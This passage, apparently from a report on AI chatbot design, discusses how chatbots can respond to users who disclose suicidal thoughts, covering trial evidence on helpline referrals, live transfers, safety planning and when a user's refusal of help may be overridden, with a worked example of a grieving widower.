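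Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given a tailored message chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those given general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People given the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to get in touch later, but the helpline is anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether they did. Together, the two trials provide modest support for asking about barriers. Both used short, prewritten replies, so they don't show whether a chatbot that can discuss someone's particular fear would do better.

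### A live transfer or a phone number?

No trial seems to have randomly offered chatbot users either a live transfer or a phone number. The Dutch study provides some indirect evidence. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's test for suicidal thoughts go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of a group selected for its reluctance pressed a button that took them straight there. A direct connection may have removed a step at which people give up. But these people had volunteered for a study and had to choose between two buttons, and pressing one doesn't mean they spoke to anybody.

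The reasons Koko's users gave also favour a live transfer by text. More than half wanted to chat, and some had no phone, so a phone number suited them poorly. A live transfer won't help users who object to talking to any human, so the system should offer it as a choice.

A system that can only refer users elsewhere can still make sure the referral works. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that Youper, a mental health app, made its helpline links hard to find in the chat. Some did nothing when tapped, and one led to a list on Wikipedia. Wysa, another app, let users call a helpline with one tap. Only Ash, a third app, showed which lines were currently open, by sending users to an outside directory. A developer could easily copy both features.

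### Bridging the wait

A user who accepts a live transfer may still have to wait, since crisis lines sometimes take several minutes to answer a text. The system should tell the user roughly how long it may take and stay in the conversation. It should first ask whether the user has already hurt themselves, might act before the counsellor arrives, or has anyone with them. The answers help determine whether the user needs an ambulance now or there is time for other steps.

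The system can then ask the user to move anything they might use to hurt themselves out of reach, perhaps by giving it to someone else for the night. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna gave this kind of advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2.3%.

If the user is calm enough, the next step is a safety plan, which should include the signs that things are getting worse and where the user will go if that happens. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes strong evidence that a similar method, crisis response planning, reduces suicidal thoughts and behaviour in adults. A *feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* tested a chat version with 51 adolescents aged 14 to 18, split between three kinds of session, which is too few to show whether it prevents suicide attempts. A plan made with a chatbot may also work less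 well than one made with a clinician, so the counsellor should go over it when they arrive.

The system can also help the user prepare to talk. Someone who doesn't know what to say to a crisis line can rehearse the first two sentences, or draft them as a text message. An expert in the study by Ajmani and colleagues suggested asking whether the user has a place or person to go to for support the next day. This works even when no human is free that night, because it gives the user something definite to do in the morning.

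All this will be harder in some products than in others. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a companion app in which a young person has been chatting for months with a zany alien. If the alien suddenly turns into an authoritative helper, the change may be jarring, but handling a suicidal crisis in character would be just as wrong. I would rather the app drop the character and explain why, because a confused user is in less danger than one who thinks the crisis is part of a game. The system also shouldn't promise to check on the user in the morning unless it can start a conversation itself.

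### When to override a refusal

Repeating an offer doesn't override a refusal, because the user can still say no. Kaveladze and colleagues want a chatbot to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects, but the user still decides whether to seek it. A system overrides a refusal only when it brings in someone against the user's wishes.

Overriding an adult's refusal should be rare. An adult who wishes they were dead but doesn't intend to act can refuse a counsellor, and can refuse to have anyone tell their family. Forced intervention can cause serious harm, and it is hard to justify when there is still time to persuade the person. If the user has already made an attempt, or intends to act within hours and rejects every way of staying safe, a trained person should take over despite the refusal and decide whether active rescue is necessary. The same applies if the user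 is in immediate danger and too confused, psychotic or drunk to understand what they are refusing.

A chatbot company without trained staff, or without any way to find the user, can't do this. Its system can only keep urging the user to call emergency services or go to another person, and it should tell the user clearly that nobody is on the way.

A child's refusal should count for less than an adult's, especially if the child is young. Kaveladze and colleagues limit their proposal to adults and older adolescents, and want stricter safeguards and less freedom of choice for younger children. If a child is in acute crisis, an adult has to know even if the child objects, but that adult shouldn't automatically be a parent. Practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study worried about replies that sent children to parents who might be using drugs, and one warned that telling parents about a pregnancy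 could be life-threatening in some communities.

The system should ask which adult the child feels safe with before anyone contacts the family. If the danger is at home, the right contact may be a children's helpline, a child protection service or the police. Outside an acute crisis, the system should mostly try to persuade the child to accept help. Ohio State notes that young people avoid mental health services partly because they fear that asking for help will automatically involve their caregivers, and a chatbot that alerted parents to every sad conversation would confirm that fear.

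### From first disclosure to second offer

A widower asking for help with a letter to his landlord writes that his daughter would be better off without him. The system pauses work on the letter, says it is sorry about his wife, and asks whether he is thinking of killing himself. He answers that he thinks about it most nights but wouldn't do anything. It asks whether he has thought about how or when, and he says no. It thanks him for telling it and suggests the 988 line, with buttons to call or text.

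He refuses because he doesn't want to talk to a stranger who will send the police round. Going by the audit, Gemini 3.7 Flash would probably recommend the line again, and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably keep talking with him and leave the subject for later. A better reply would be to accept his answer for now and ask what he thinks would happen if he called. He says the neighbours would see a police car and his daughter would hear about it.

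The system can now respond to his actual worry. It explains that counsellors first try to agree on a plan with the caller and send emergency help only in a small share of cases, when they think someone is in immediate danger. It doesn't promise that the police never come. Then it asks how he expects to get through tonight. He says the radio helps, and mentions a former colleague who lost his own wife two years ago. Together, the system and the user write a two-line message asking the colleague to meet for coffee, which the user will send in the morning. They also finish the letter, since the rent is part of what keeps him awake.

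About twenty minutes after the first offer, the system suggests texting 988 instead of calling. It drafts a first message that he can change, saying that his wife died in March, he has been having thoughts of suicide, and he doesn't want to be alone with them tonight. If he agrees and has to wait, the system keeps talking with him. If he says no again, it leaves the button and the plan on the screen and asks him to use them if the thoughts get stronger. Nobody texts his daughter, because he has said that he doesn't intend to act and hasn't agreed to let anyone contact her.

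If he instead said that he meant to die that night, and refused the crisis line, the colleague and every other way of staying safe, the system would alert a trained person without his agreement and tell him it was doing so. If the company had nobody to alert, the system would keep asking him to call the emergency services or wake a neighbour, and would leave the letter until later.
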